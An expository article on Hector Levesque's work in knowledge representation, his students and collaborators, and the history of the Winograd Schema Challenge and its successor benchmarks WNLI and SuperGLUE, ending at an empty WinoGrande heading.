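# Hector Levesque's influence: his students, the commonsense reasoning community and the benchmarks that followed the Winograd schema

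## Levesque's students, collaborators and offices in AI

Hector Levesque is a Canadian computer scientist who has worked since the 1970s on how machines can represent knowledge about the world and draw conclusions from it. Outside his field he is known mainly for the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test he proposed in 2011 in which a machine must identify what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Most of the work that won him awards is older and deals with other problems.

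According to the University of Toronto's *Biography of Hector Levesque*, Levesque took all three of his degrees at Toronto, finishing his doctorate in 1981. He then went to the Fairchild Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence Research in Palo Alto and returned in 1984 to join the Toronto faculty, where he stayed until he retired in 2014.

Levesque's field is knowledge representation, the branch of AI in which researchers write down what a system knows in a formal language so that the system can derive conclusions from it. If the system holds "every surgeon is a doctor" and "Ana is a surgeon", it should be able to conclude that Ana is a doctor, although nobody entered that fact. Commonsense reasoning is the part of the field that deals with everyday conclusions about objects, people and events, which nearly all humans draw without training and find too obvious to mention. For example, if somebody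 carries a cup of coffee into the kitchen, the coffee is now in the kitchen too.

A richer formal language lets a system hold more kinds of knowledge, but working out what follows from that knowledge can take impossibly long. In 1984 Levesque and Ronald Brachman showed how sharp this tradeoff can be. In a small language for describing categories, a program could quickly decide whether one description was more general than another, but adding one innocent-looking construct made the question intractable. Levesque looked for ways around that result in much of his later work, and so did his best-known student.

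### Bart Selman and the satisfiability work

Bart Selman wrote a master's thesis at Toronto in 1985 under the computational linguist Graeme Hirst, according to *Diaspora*, Hirst's list of his former students. He completed his doctorate under Levesque in 1991 with a thesis on tractable default reasoning, which means efficiently drawing conclusions that hold unless something contradicts them ("birds fly"). In 1992, Selman, Levesque and David Mitchell published two papers on satisfiability.

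Gent and Walsh (1993) define propositional satisfiability as the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a formula makes the formula true. Take this one:

(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)

Each bracket is a clause, and all three must be true at the same time. One can try all eight assignments of three variables, but n variables have 2ⁿ assignments, and no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

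Selman, Levesque and Mitchell (1992), in *A New Method for Solving Hard Satisfiability Problems*, introduced a search procedure, GSAT, that makes no attempt to be systematic. It starts from a random assignment. For every variable it counts how many clauses would be false if that variable alone changed its value, and it makes the change that leaves the fewest, picking at random among ties. Suppose the random start happens to make everything false:

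| Assignment | a or b | not a or c | not b or not c | False clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and c all false | false | true | true | 1 |
| after flipping a | true | false | true | 1 |
| after flipping b | true | true | true | 0 |
| after flipping c | false | true | true | 1 |

GSAT flips b and is done.

This formula is too small for the search to get stuck, because two of its eight assignments satisfy it and each of the other six is one flip away from one of those two. In a large formula, the search can reach an assignment that no single flip improves. GSAT still makes the best flip available, even if the number of false clauses stays the same or rises. If it hasn't found a solution after a fixed number of flips, it starts again from a new random assignment.

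GSAT cannot prove that a formula has no solution, because a failed search may have missed one. The older Davis-Putnam procedure can, because it sets variables one at a time, follows the consequences and backs up at each contradiction until it has covered every case. But on hard random formulas, Selman and colleagues used GSAT to solve problems about ten times larger than Davis-Putnam or similar methods could handle. They also got quick results on structured problems such as graph colouring and placing n queens on a board so that none attacks another.

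At the end of the abstract, Selman and colleagues made a suggestion of interest to knowledge representation, which was to recast some reasoning tasks as a search for one assignment that works. Researchers had traditionally treated many reasoning tasks as theorem proving. Proving that a conclusion follows from what a system knows means ruling out every assignment that would make the knowledge true and the conclusion false. Planning suits the search approach well because the starting point, the goal and the effects of actions can be encoded as clauses, so that any satisfying assignment describes a plan.

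Many random formulas are easy to solve, so a solver's speed on them can mean little. Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992), in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, ran large-scale experiments to find out which ones are hard. For formulas with three variables in each clause, difficulty depends on the ratio of clauses to variables. When the ratio is low, a solver soon finds a solution because there are few constraints, and when it is high, the solver can soon report that there is none because contradictions turn up early. The hard formulas lie in between, and difficulty peaks at about 4.3 clauses per variable, or about 430 clauses for 100 variables.

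Large formulas also stop having solutions at roughly that point. *The Statistical Mechanics of k-Satisfaction* cites the experiments of Mitchell and colleagues among the evidence for a threshold near 4.3, below which nearly all large formulas have a solution and above which nearly none do. Mathematicians had already proved that the threshold is exactly 1 for clauses of two variables, but they did not yet have a proof for clauses of three.

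A short calculation gives an upper bound on the threshold. A random three-variable clause fails under one of the eight settings of its variables, so any given assignment satisfies it with probability 7/8. With n variables and m clauses, the average number of satisfying assignments is therefore 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ, which shrinks towards zero once there are more than about 5.2 clauses per variable. The measured threshold is lower because a few formulas with huge numbers of solutions raise the average.

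Mitchell and colleagues offered their hard formulas as a benchmark for solvers. They worried that a test can look difficult but be easy, and this concern arose again in a different form with the Winograd schemas.

### Selman's later public role

Selman moved on to AT&T Bell Laboratories and then Cornell, and from 2020 to 2022 he was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. He remained interested in satisfiability. According to AIhub's *Bart Selman's presidential address at #AAAI2022* (2022), the first example in his address was the Erdős discrepancy conjecture. It concerns sequences of +1s and −1s, and the running sums of all the terms, of every second term, of every third term, and so on. In 2014 a satisfiability solver showed that all these sums can be kept between −2 and 2 for 1,160 terms but no more. The proof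 had more than a billion steps.

Selman worked on the risks of AI before his presidency. In 2008 he and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft chaired a panel on the long-term future of AI, which AAAI asked to examine public and scientific anxieties and consider whether research needed guidelines. In a May 2021 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Bart Selman on the Promises and Perils of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Selman said the panel had generally thought it was almost too early to worry. He thought that was correct at the time, but by 2021 he no longer did. He said researchers should be aware of existential risk, though he could not specify a timescale, and he expected attacks on computer networks to become a practical problem much sooner. His greatest short-term concern was that the economic gains from AI would go to a small group of people.

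He supported research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue their objectives in ways that respect human values, but he thought people in the field tended to overlook how little humans agree on their values. He also said he would welcome papers on existential risk at AAAI's conference, which was receiving around 10,000 submissions, though he had not personally seen one there.

In the interview, Selman discussed Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes around a warehouse. His group had trained a neural network that solved puzzles needing 1,500 to 2,000 steps, while traditional planners managed about a hundred. Human players quickly learn that a box pushed into a corner is stuck there, but the network had no general concept of a corner. It avoided only the particular corners where boxes had got stuck during training. Selman made a similar point about machine translation,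 guessing that a network that translates well "understands next to nothing about a text". He was talking about the systems of 2021, and he hedged by adding that he had learned never to say deep learning can't do something, because a few years later it does.

In May 2023 Selman signed the Center for AI Safety's Statement on AI Risk, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He also signed a milder letter from nineteen past, serving and incoming presidents of AAAI, including Brachman. It lists errors, bias, privacy, misuse and jobs as concerns but does not mention extinction. The two are consistent, but the letter alone would understate how seriously Selman takes the risk of extinction. In *The State of AI*, his slides for a panel of the US National Science Board, Selman (2024) described an "incredible acceleration of progress".

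### Yves Lespérance and the Golog languages

The records confirm one other doctoral student, Yves Lespérance, now at York University in Toronto. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists his thesis as *A Formal Theory of Indexical Knowledge and Action* (Toronto, 1991), with Levesque and Hirst as joint advisors. Indexical knowledge depends on who has it, where and when, such as "the box is two metres in front of me". A robot that can tell the box is straight ahead can fetch it without a map, while a robot that has only the box's map coordinates must also know its own position. Earlier theories of action had mostly described knowledge from an objective viewpoint, which obscures this difference.

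Lespérance then worked with the Cognitive Robotics Group, which Levesque led with the Toronto logician Ray Reiter. The group's main product was Golog, short for "alGOl in LOGic", a programming language for agents. A Golog program outlines what to do but leaves some choices open. For example, a lift controller might repeat these steps while any call button is on: choose a floor whose button is on, go there, and open the door. The program does not specify which floor to choose. The programmer also supplies logical axioms that state what must hold before each action is possible and what each action changes. The interpreter uses these to find a sequence of actions that completes the program. *The Cognitive Robotics Group*, a University of Toronto page, mentions trials on a robot controller, meeting scheduling and business process modelling.

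Golog runs one process at a time. In 1997 Giuseppe De Giacomo, Lespérance and Levesque extended it to ConGolog, which adds concurrent processes, prioritized interrupts, and events the agent did not cause, such as somebody pressing a button while the lift is moving. A later version, IndiGolog, lets the agent act and sense as it goes, whereas Golog had to find a complete course of action before taking the first step.

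This line of work continues. Lespérance lists seven papers for 2025 in *Recent Publications by Yves Lespérance and Students*. One, with Bita Banihashemi and De Giacomo in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, is about abstraction, which relates a detailed description of an agent's actions to a simpler one so that one can plan with the simple version and trust the result. Three others are about which earlier actions caused an outcome, or what an agent can know about those causes. Shakil Khan, a co-author of all three, completed his doctorate under Lespérance in 2018. A fifth paper is about how an agent should manage intentions that change.

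Levesque had more students than these two. CS-CAN/INFOCAN's *Hector Levesque*, a citation for a lifetime achievement award from the Canadian computer science association, says that most of his graduate students hold academic or research posts in Canada, the US, Europe, Asia and Australia, but does not name them. The University of Toronto's *Alumni* page lists no one under its heading for his past students. Several younger researchers repeatedly co-authored papers with him, and some of them were surely his students, but a joint paper does not establish that.

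### Collaborators

Brachman is Levesque's longest-standing collaborator. ML Anthology's *Levesque, Hector J* lists their joint papers from 1982 to 2022. In the early 1980s they built KRYPTON, a system that separated definitions (what a surgeon is) from assertions (Ana is a surgeon) and used a different reasoning method for each. KRYPTON and the 1984 result on tractability are part of the early history of description logics, a family of formal languages for defining categories.

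Levesque and Philip Cohen developed a theory of intention, first published in 1987 as *Intention = Choice + Commitment*. It builds on the philosopher Michael Bratman's idea that an intention is more than a desire because it settles what the agent will do and commits the agent to doing it. Cohen and Levesque defined intention in terms of persistent goals. An agent has a persistent goal if it believes that something is not yet true, wants it to become true, and will keep wanting this until it believes that the thing is true or never will be. An agent intends an action if it has the persistent goal of having done the action while believing, just beforehand, that it was about to do it. The condition about belief stops an agent from fulfilling an intention by accident.

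The definition also handles side effects. A patient who intends to have a tooth filled and expects it to hurt does not intend the pain, because the patient would not be committed to being hurt if the dentist turned out to have a painless method. However, an agent that drops a goal only when it is achieved or impossible is rather fanatical, so Cohen and Levesque added a version in which the agent may also drop the goal when its reason for having it no longer applies.

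They extended the idea to teams in *On Acting Together* (1990), with José Nunes. If two people are looking for a lost key and one finds it, that person cannot just go home, because a joint commitment leaves each member with the goal of telling the others that the search is over.

Besides working on Golog, Reiter developed a workable solution to the frame problem, which is how to tell a machine what an action leaves unchanged without listing every such fact. In 1993, Levesque and Richard Scherl extended his solution to actions that change only what the agent knows, such as reading a thermometer.

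The University of Toronto's *People* page for cognitive robotics lists De Giacomo and Gerhard Lakemeyer as external collaborators. De Giacomo worked on ConGolog and IndiGolog. Lakemeyer and Levesque developed the logic of "only knowing", which Levesque had introduced in 1987. This logic can state that a list of what a system knows is complete, which is necessary to conclude that the system does not know, for example, Ana's phone number. In a 2019 paper, they were still working on the long-standing question of how much time reasoning takes. They presented a logic of limited belief that keeps each round of reasoning tractable and reaches every valid conclusion if given enough rounds.

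### Offices and awards

According to his University of Toronto biography, Levesque helped found the International Conference on Principles of Knowledge Representation and Reasoning (KR). The full paper on the Winograd schemas appeared at this peer-reviewed meeting in 2012. He was conference chair of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the main general meetings in AI, in 2001, and president of its board of trustees from 2001 to 2003. The conference chair oversees a single meeting, but a separate programme chair runs the selection of papers. The trustees choose where later meetings are held and appoint the people who run them. These positions show that colleagues trusted him, but they gave him little say over what other researchers worked on.

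Levesque's awards are better evidence of what colleagues thought of his research. In 1985 he became the first non-American to receive IJCAI's Computers and Thought Award, which is for outstanding young scientists. AAAI gave best paper awards to four of his papers, two of them in 1984. The 1990 journal version of his work with Cohen on intention won the first Influential Paper Award of the International Foundation for Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems in 2006. In 2013 IJCAI gave him its Research Excellence Award, which honours a whole career. In his award lecture, he told colleagues that AI researchers were settling for superficial tricks.

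## The case for the Winograd schema as a test of common sense, and the early doubts

In that lecture, *On Our Best Behaviour*, Levesque illustrated such tricks with the question of whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase. People work this out from crocodiles' short legs and the height of the hedges. A program could instead search for reports of crocodiles in steeplechases, find none and answer no. That answer would be right, but the same method would wrongly give a no for gazelles. Levesque wanted questions on which such shortcuts fail, and he recommended the Winograd schemas he had proposed two years earlier.

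### How a schema works

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one or two words, where the change flips what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. The best-known one is Levesque's:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

"It" refers to the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. The word that differs between the twin sentences, "big" or "small", is called the special word. A machine taking the test sees only one of the twins and must choose between the trophy and the suitcase. People choose correctly because they know a fact that neither sentence mentions, that a thing won't fit in a container if the thing is too big or the container is too small.

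The Winograd schema is named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, whose 1972 book included the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" refers to the demonstrators instead of the councilmen. Winograd pointed out that a program translating the sentence into French would have to know which group "they" referred to, because French has a masculine and a feminine "they".

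Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern set three rules for a good schema in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012). People should find the answer so easily that they don't notice the ambiguity. A program should not be able to find it just by checking which noun can go with the special word. And the schema should be "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistic about a large body of text reveals the answer.

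"The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" breaks the second rule. Its twin has "carcinogenic" in place of "pregnant". Only the women could be pregnant and only the pills could be carcinogenic, so a program could work out what "they" refers to in both sentences while ignoring the rest of the words. Linguists call such limits on which words go together selectional restrictions.

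The schema "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", whose twin replaces "fast" with "slow", has a subtler fault. Either vehicle can go fast or slow, but people write about fast racecars far more often than about fast school buses, so a program could pick the racecar from word counts alone. Levesque and colleagues replaced the racecar with a delivery truck, which removed that association and made the answer depend on which vehicle zoomed by the other.

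Other candidate schemas fail because people find them unclear. In "Frank was jealous when Bill said that he was the winner", Bill clearly won. Changing "jealous" to "pleased" is meant to make Frank the winner, but Frank might be pleased that Bill won. The repaired version makes Bill a longtime rival and has Frank feel either "vindicated" or "crushed".

The twins protect the test against rules based on grammar or word order. A program that always chooses the nearest noun before the pronoun would answer "suitcase" for both trophy sentences, which is right for "small" and wrong for "big". Any rule that ignores the special word likewise gives the same answer for both twins and is right for only one. If the tester picks one twin from each schema at random, a program using such a rule has exactly a 50% chance of answering each one correctly. On a test of 50 schemas, it would average 25 correct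 answers, and its chance of getting 45 or more would be about two in a billion.

Picking a twin at random does not defeat a rule that uses the special word, since a program that links racecars with speed would get both of the racecar twins right. The test therefore also depends on the Google-proof rule, which takes judgement to apply. *A Collection of Winograd Schemas*, the online list that Ernest Davis edits, includes one about Joe, who still loses at tennis to his uncle "even though he is 30 years older" (or "younger"). Davis worried that "uncle" might be associated with "older". Google reported about 50% more pages for "uncle older" than for "uncle younger", but "older" on its own was nearly four times as common as "younger", so he kept the schema. He also warned that Google's page counts were notoriously unreliable.

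### An alternative to Turing's test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that if an interrogator cannot tell a machine from a person after a long typed conversation, people should be prepared to say the machine thinks. Levesque and colleagues agreed that behaviour is the right thing to judge, but they thought conversation was a poor way to judge it. A machine trying to pass for human has to lie or dodge when asked how tall it is. Human interrogators are also forgiving. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, convinced some people that it was a psychiatrist, largely by encouraging them to keep talking. In the Loebner competition, a restricted version of Turing's test, judges had five minutes with each contestant, and the programs filled the time with jokes and canned small talk. Even after a long conversation, judges can disagree about the same transcript.

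A schema leaves no room for any of this, because the machine has to pick one of two answers. A computer can mark the test, and Levesque and colleagues estimated that a person would need about 25 minutes for 50 questions. The questions can also be sorted by subject, such as physical or social reasoning, and by the knowledge they require, from that of a ten-year-old up to university level.

Researchers already had another test that was easy to mark, recognizing textual entailment, in which a program decides whether one sentence follows from another. Levesque and colleagues thought it was on the right track but found "follows from" too imprecise. If a report states that someone has recovered Munch's *The Scream*, readers will be nearly certain that the painting was worth more than $1,000, though this does not strictly follow. People can answer a Winograd schema question, such as what is too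 big for a suitcase, without a theory of entailment.

The proposers' strongest argument was that the sentence doesn't contain the knowledge needed to tell who feared violence, so whoever answers correctly must already have it. Using background knowledge in this way, they wrote, is what people informally call thinking. A machine that got nearly all of a wide range of unseen schemas right would therefore be doing what people do when they think.

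They distinguished the strong conclusion that a machine that passes really is thinking from the weak one that its behaviour would show thinking in a person. Like Turing, they adopted the weak one. The philosopher John Searle had argued that a system could behave perfectly without understanding anything. They replied that a system that could produce such complex behaviour without understanding was very unlikely to fit inside the universe. This reply is good for unlimited conversation but weaker for a choice between two nouns in a short sentence, where the system has much less behaviour to produce.

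### The people behind the challenge

Levesque first presented the Winograd schema test in 2011, as sole author of a paper at a biennial symposium on commonsense reasoning. The paper contained eighteen schemas he had written. The symposium's programme also included COPA, a rival test in which a program chooses the more likely cause or effect of an event. For example, the program must decide whether a man fell unconscious because an assailant hit him on the head or because the assailant took his wallet. Levesque and colleagues later objected that COPA's answers were less clear-cut and that it covered only causes and effects.

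Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote most of the collection. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that he worked on it for an hour a day over a month in the summer of 2010 and could reliably produce three schemas an hour, but almost never more. He wrote 89 schemas that month. The linguist Ray Jackendoff added four, and David Bender later added about twenty. The published collection now has 150 schemas. Researchers generally use a fixed list of 285 sentences from it, WSC285, or the first 273 of these, WSC273.

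Writing schemas was slow partly because English has conventions about pronouns that common sense cannot override. If the trophy sentence ends "because the trophy is an awkward shape and it is too small", readers no longer take "it" to be the suitcase, although nothing else makes sense. Other ideas failed the Google-proof rule. Davis tried "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite foolish", with "worthless" as the alternative, but "foolish mistake" is such a common phrase that it gives the answer away. In 2012 Davis, Levesque and Leora Morgenstern estimated that writing about 100 schemas would take one or two weeks, which they did not see as much of a problem. By 2017 Davis was telling a reporter that schemas are "not easy to come up with" (Pavlus, 2017, *The New Turing Tests*).

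The full proposal appeared at KR in 2012, which brought it to specialists in knowledge representation. Participants at the commonsense symposium in Cyprus in May 2013 agreed to make the challenge a high priority. Charles Ortiz, who worked at the speech technology company Nuance, explained in an interview (IEEE Spectrum's *Winograd Schema Challenge Results*, 2016) that commonsense researchers lacked the kind of challenge problems that researchers in areas such as computer vision could measure themselves against.

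Levesque reached a much wider audience that summer, when he delivered his award lecture at the IJCAI conference. The psychologist Gary Marcus then presented Levesque's argument to general readers in The New Yorker. His article, *Why Can't My Computer Understand Me?* (2013), used the example of asking a computer whether an alligator can run the hurdles.

In June 2014, Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy, convinced ten of thirty judges that it was human after five-minute conversations. The next month, Nuance announced a yearly Winograd Schema Challenge with a $25,000 prize for a program that matched human performance. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz organised the challenge, which Marcus also helped to develop. In January 2015, Marcus ran a workshop on alternatives to Turing's test at the AAAI conference with Francesca Rossi and Manuela Veloso.

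### The early doubts

Some researchers expected the test to be solved by methods that had little to do with common sense, and Kocijan and colleagues later collected their warnings. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told Davis in an email on 5 February 2011 that he liked Winograd's sentence but considered it one type of example among thousands. He predicted that the challenge would lead to "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for resolving pronouns but no progress on the problem of understanding. He thought a prize would attract engineers looking for tricks, who would be unlikely to move on to the deeper problem. Two months later Ed Hovy, who works on language processing, told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the challenge.

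In the 2012 paper, Levesque and colleagues expected that a system would need explicit knowledge of many things, such as space, time and emotions, but wrote that if statistical methods worked better, "so be it". A few paragraphs later, they added that a system using statistics alone, without world knowledge or anything that simulates reasoning, would not conform to the spirit of the test. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a test marked only on answers cannot exclude a system for how it reaches them. Their safeguards were to write the sentences by hand and provide no training examples.

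The designers could answer the charge of narrowness better. A program that knows only about containers will do badly on a collection that also covers blocked views, stacked sacks of potatoes and ingratitude for a college education. They believed that any system able to handle all this would know much more and have some way to learn the rest. But this was an assumption about how a successful system would have to work, and Hofstadter disputed it.

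Some evidence already supported him. In 2012 Altaf Rahman and Vincent Ng used a mix of machine learning techniques to reach 73% on twin sentences written by 30 undergraduates. Three years later another group reached about 76% on the same sentences. Both scores are far above 50%. But the students' sentences often broke the rules for a proper schema, so part of the success may have come from the kind of word association that Davis worked to keep out.

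After Morgenstern presented the paper at KR 2012, Craig Boutilier observed that researchers tend to solve challenges sooner or later. He asked whether the authors would be convinced that a system was intelligent if all they knew about it was that it had succeeded at this one. The weak claim in the paper allowed them to say no. Ortiz gave roughly that answer to IEEE Spectrum in 2016, saying that a winning program would have shown a significant amount of commonsense knowledge but that many other problems in AI would remain.

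Dan Weld argued at the 2015 workshop that researchers will learn to game any narrow test without making real progress. Ortiz and other researchers had already suggested a remedy in 2013, which was to require a system to explain why it chose one noun over the other.

The contest rules, described by Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz in *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2016), gave potential winners three weeks to submit a paper describing their algorithms and sources of knowledge. If the paper could not plausibly account for the program's success, the committee could make the team demonstrate that the program worked as described. This would have caught a team that cheated, but an honest description of a purely statistical program would have satisfied the rules, and the program itself never had to give a reason for any answer.

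### The only competition

The contest took place in July 2016 at IJCAI in New York. The organisers used 60 pronoun disambiguation problems in the first round instead of Winograd schemas. Each problem had an ambiguous pronoun in a passage of real text, with no twin sentence. In one of the organisers' examples, a donkey wishes that a wart on its leg would disappear, "and it did", where "it" could be the donkey, the leg or the wart. The organisers took the contest passages, some of which they edited, from authors such as Laura Ingalls Wilder and P. G. Wodehouse.

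Morgenstern and colleagues explained that they started with real text because a yearly contest would use up Winograd schemas faster than they could write new ones, and they wanted to save the schemas for systems that had a chance of solving them. They also favored real text because ambiguous pronouns are common in it, whereas almost nobody writes Winograd schemas by accident, and because passages by many authors might draw on knowledge that a few test designers would not think of. Without a twin sentence, though, there is no guarantee that a program isn't picking up the answer from sentence structure.

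Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz (2016), in *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*, report that the organisers first tested 108 problems on 19 people, most of them computer science students and not native speakers of English. The participants chose the intended answer 91% of the time. Random guessing would average 44% rather than 50%, because 34 of the problems had three or more candidate answers. The organisers then picked 60 problems on which nearly everyone had agreed. A program had to get 90% to reach the second round, which would use real schemas.

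Four teams entered six systems. In *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report two sets of results for Quan Liu's three systems, because unexpected punctuation in the input file had caused them problems on a handful of questions.

| System | Correct out of 60 | With corrected input |
|---|---|---|
| Patrick Dhondt | 27 | |
| Denis Robert | 19 | |
| Nicos Isaak | 29 | |
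| Quan Liu (1) | 28 | 29 |
| Quan Liu (2) | 29 | 35 |
| Quan Liu (3) | 27 | 35 |

The best score was therefore 58% (35 of 60) after the correction and 48% (29 of 60) before it. If the 44% figure holds for these 60 problems, a guesser would average about 26 correct answers and often get 29, but would get 35 or more only once or twice in a hundred attempts. Liu's two best systems probably did better than guessing, though not by much.

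Liu's systems used neural networks. Most of the others reasoned from stored knowledge, which was closer to what the designers had hoped for. But according to Kocijan and colleagues, their builders had put in only the knowledge needed for the examples already published, and the systems did no better than chance on new passages.

No system came near 90%, so the organisers did not hold the second round or use the 60 schema sentences they had prepared for it. No program was tested on a schema in the contest, although Pavlus mistakenly described it as a test on 60 Winograd schemas. The contest showed that pronouns in real text were still hard for programs in 2016, but it did not test the twin design.

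The organisers offered the contest again at the AAAI conference in 2018, but it never ran a second time. They planned to turn it into an offline competition, but then Nuance withdrew its sponsorship and the prize. According to Commonsense Reasoning, groups at Microsoft, Facebook and the Allen Institute were working on the problem without a prize by 2019. By the end of that year, a language model had scored above 90% on WSC273.

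## Rebuilding the test: WNLI, the SuperGLUE version and WinoGrande

After the 2016 contest, most of the people working with the Winograd schema were builders of benchmarks, the shared test sets on which developers compare their language models. They thought that deciding what a pronoun refers to was still a good test of common sense, but that there were too few sentences and that these did not suit the way developers trained and scored models. In 2018 and 2019 they recast the test twice and then produced a far larger one.

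### WNLI

In *GLUE*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) combined nine English tasks into one benchmark with a public leaderboard and a single average score. In every task, a model had to label one sentence or a pair of sentences. To fit the Winograd schemas into this format, they turned each pronoun question into a question about whether one sentence follows from another, and called the result WNLI, for Winograd natural language inference.

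WNLI uses the textual entailment format, which Levesque and his co-authors had decided against. In this format, Winograd's sentence about the city councilmen who refused the demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence" becomes the premise. The hypothesis repeats the end of the sentence with a noun in place of "they". "The city councilmen feared violence" is labeled true because it follows from the premise, and "The demonstrators feared violence" is labeled false because it does not.

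The training set had 634 items, split evenly between true and false, and many came from the public collection of schemas. The 146 test items came from passages in fiction books that the designers of the original challenge had shared privately. Of these, 95 were false, probably because a passage with three candidate nouns yields one true hypothesis and two false ones. A program that always answered "false" would therefore score 65.1%. Some items also lacked a twin, so WNLI lost some of the protection that twin sentences give.

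WNLI also had a fault in its development set, which developers use to check a model before submitting it for the real test. Some sentences appeared in both the training and development sets, but with a different noun in the hypothesis and so the opposite label. Suppose a model is trained on the councilmen sentence with "The demonstrators feared violence", labelled false. If it memorises that this sentence goes with "false", it will get the development item about the councilmen wrong. A model could score far below 50% this way, and its developers would learn very little about how it would do on the test passages.

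None of the models that Wang and colleagues trained beat 65.1%, so they entered the score for always giving the most frequent answer. Google's BERT, released that October, did no better. BERT is a language model that learned by predicting words blanked out of a large body of text. Developers can then fine-tune it by training it further on examples of one task. According to *BERT* (2018), every trained system on the leaderboard had scored below 65.1% on WNLI, so the BERT team submitted the majority answer for every item.

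Some developers concluded that WNLI was broken, but Nangia and Bowman (2019) defended it in *Human vs. Muppet* by testing people. They gave crowdworkers 20 practice items and took the majority vote of five workers on each test item, which was right 95.9% of the time. The best models were close to the human score or above it on most of the other GLUE tasks, but more than 30 points behind on WNLI. Nangia and Bowman concluded that neural networks learned poorly from small training sets without simple cues, and that developers did not always admit this. The human score shows that the items made sense, but not that the models were failing for lack of common sense. Another result from the same month suggested that part of the problem was how developers had posed the question.

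### Turning the items back into pronoun questions

Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019) undid the conversion in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Each hypothesis copies part of its premise, so a program can line the two up and find the pronoun that the noun replaced. The program blanks out this pronoun and uses BERT to estimate how likely each noun in the sentence is to fill the blank. If the noun in the hypothesis is the most likely, the program answers "true". BERT had already learned to fill blanks in its original training, but it had to learn to judge entailment from a few hundred examples.

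They also fine-tuned BERT on pronoun problems, adjusting it to reduce this quantity for each training sentence:

L = −log P(right) + α × max(0, log P(wrong) − log P(right) + β)

P(right) and P(wrong) are the probabilities that BERT gives to the two candidates. The first term falls as the right candidate becomes more probable. The second adds a penalty unless the right candidate leads by a margin. With the values they chose, α = 20 and β = 0.2, the penalty disappears once the right candidate is about 1.22 times as probable as the wrong one.

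Some of the training sentences came from Rahman and Ng's collection, written by undergraduates, minus six that also appear in WSC273. The other 2.4 million were extracted automatically from Wikipedia. In each of these, a noun occurs twice and the second occurrence is blanked out. Kocijan and colleagues judged 8.5% of a sample of 200 Wikipedia sentences to be unsolvable, with about equal numbers of easy and hard ones among the rest.

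The fully trained model scored 74.7% on WNLI, or 109 of the 146 items, and was the first its developers knew of to beat a program that always answers "false". Most of the gain came from the extra training. In the new format but without fine-tuning, BERT scored 65.8%, one item more than that program. Fine-tuning on the students' sentences alone raised this to 71.9%. The pronoun format therefore helped mainly by letting developers train on pronoun problems from elsewhere.

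Twin sentences were also useful for training. Kocijan and colleagues fine-tuned one model on half of the students' sentences, with the pairs intact, and another on a half containing only one sentence from each pair. The first model scored 70.3% on WSC273 and the second scored 66.3%.

Other developers took up the method at once. Facebook's RoBERTa was a version of BERT trained for longer and on about ten times as much text. *RoBERTa* (2019) reports that its developers found the entailment format hard to work with, so they used items with the pronoun and candidate already marked, and a loss based on that of Kocijan and colleagues. As a result, they could use only the true training items, fewer than half of the total. Even so, a group of RoBERTa models voting together reached 89.0% by July 2019. A rival, XLNet, scored 90.4%, a difference of only two items on such a small test.

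According to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), Google's developers trained T5, a model that answers every task by writing text, to name the noun that a pronoun stands for instead of using WNLI's training data. For WNLI, they then compared the model's answer with the noun in the hypothesis. Many researchers dropped WNLI, and *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025) describes leaving it out of GLUE results as standard practice.

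### The SuperGLUE version

By July 2019 the best GLUE average, 88.4, had passed the human estimate of 87.1. Many of the researchers behind GLUE had already prepared a harder successor, *SuperGLUE*, with eight tasks (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019). They kept the Winograd schemas, one of the two hardest tasks in GLUE, and added COPA, the test of causes and effects.

The SuperGLUE version drops the entailment format. A model receives a passage with one pronoun and one noun phrase marked, and must say whether the pronoun refers to that phrase. The dataset has 554 training, 104 development and 146 test items. No sentence appears in more than one set, which removes the trap in WNLI's development set.

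The constant answer still scored 65.1%. BERT, fine-tuned in the simplest way, scored 64.3%, which Wang and colleagues attributed to the small training set and the lack of extra data. Crowdworkers got every item right in the sample they labelled. The 35-point gap was the largest on any SuperGLUE task. The test items were essentially the ones in WNLI, on which people had scored 95.9%. The entailment wording may therefore have lowered people's scores by a few points too, though the two groups of workers were different.

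The machine score then rose to 89%, but in *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020) doubted that reasoning had improved as much. Their co-author Samuel Bowman had helped build both GLUE and SuperGLUE. The team varied how the task was set up but kept the underlying problem the same. Letting a model compare the candidates, as in a multiple-choice question, added 2 to 6 points over asking it about one candidate at a time. Models were also extremely sensitive to training settings, though some newer techniques reduced this sensitivity. Two to six points is a small part of a rise of more than 20, but a model whose success depends on its training settings is a poor measure of progress in common sense. Liu and colleagues asked future benchmark builders to specify more of these choices in advance.

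### WinoGrande

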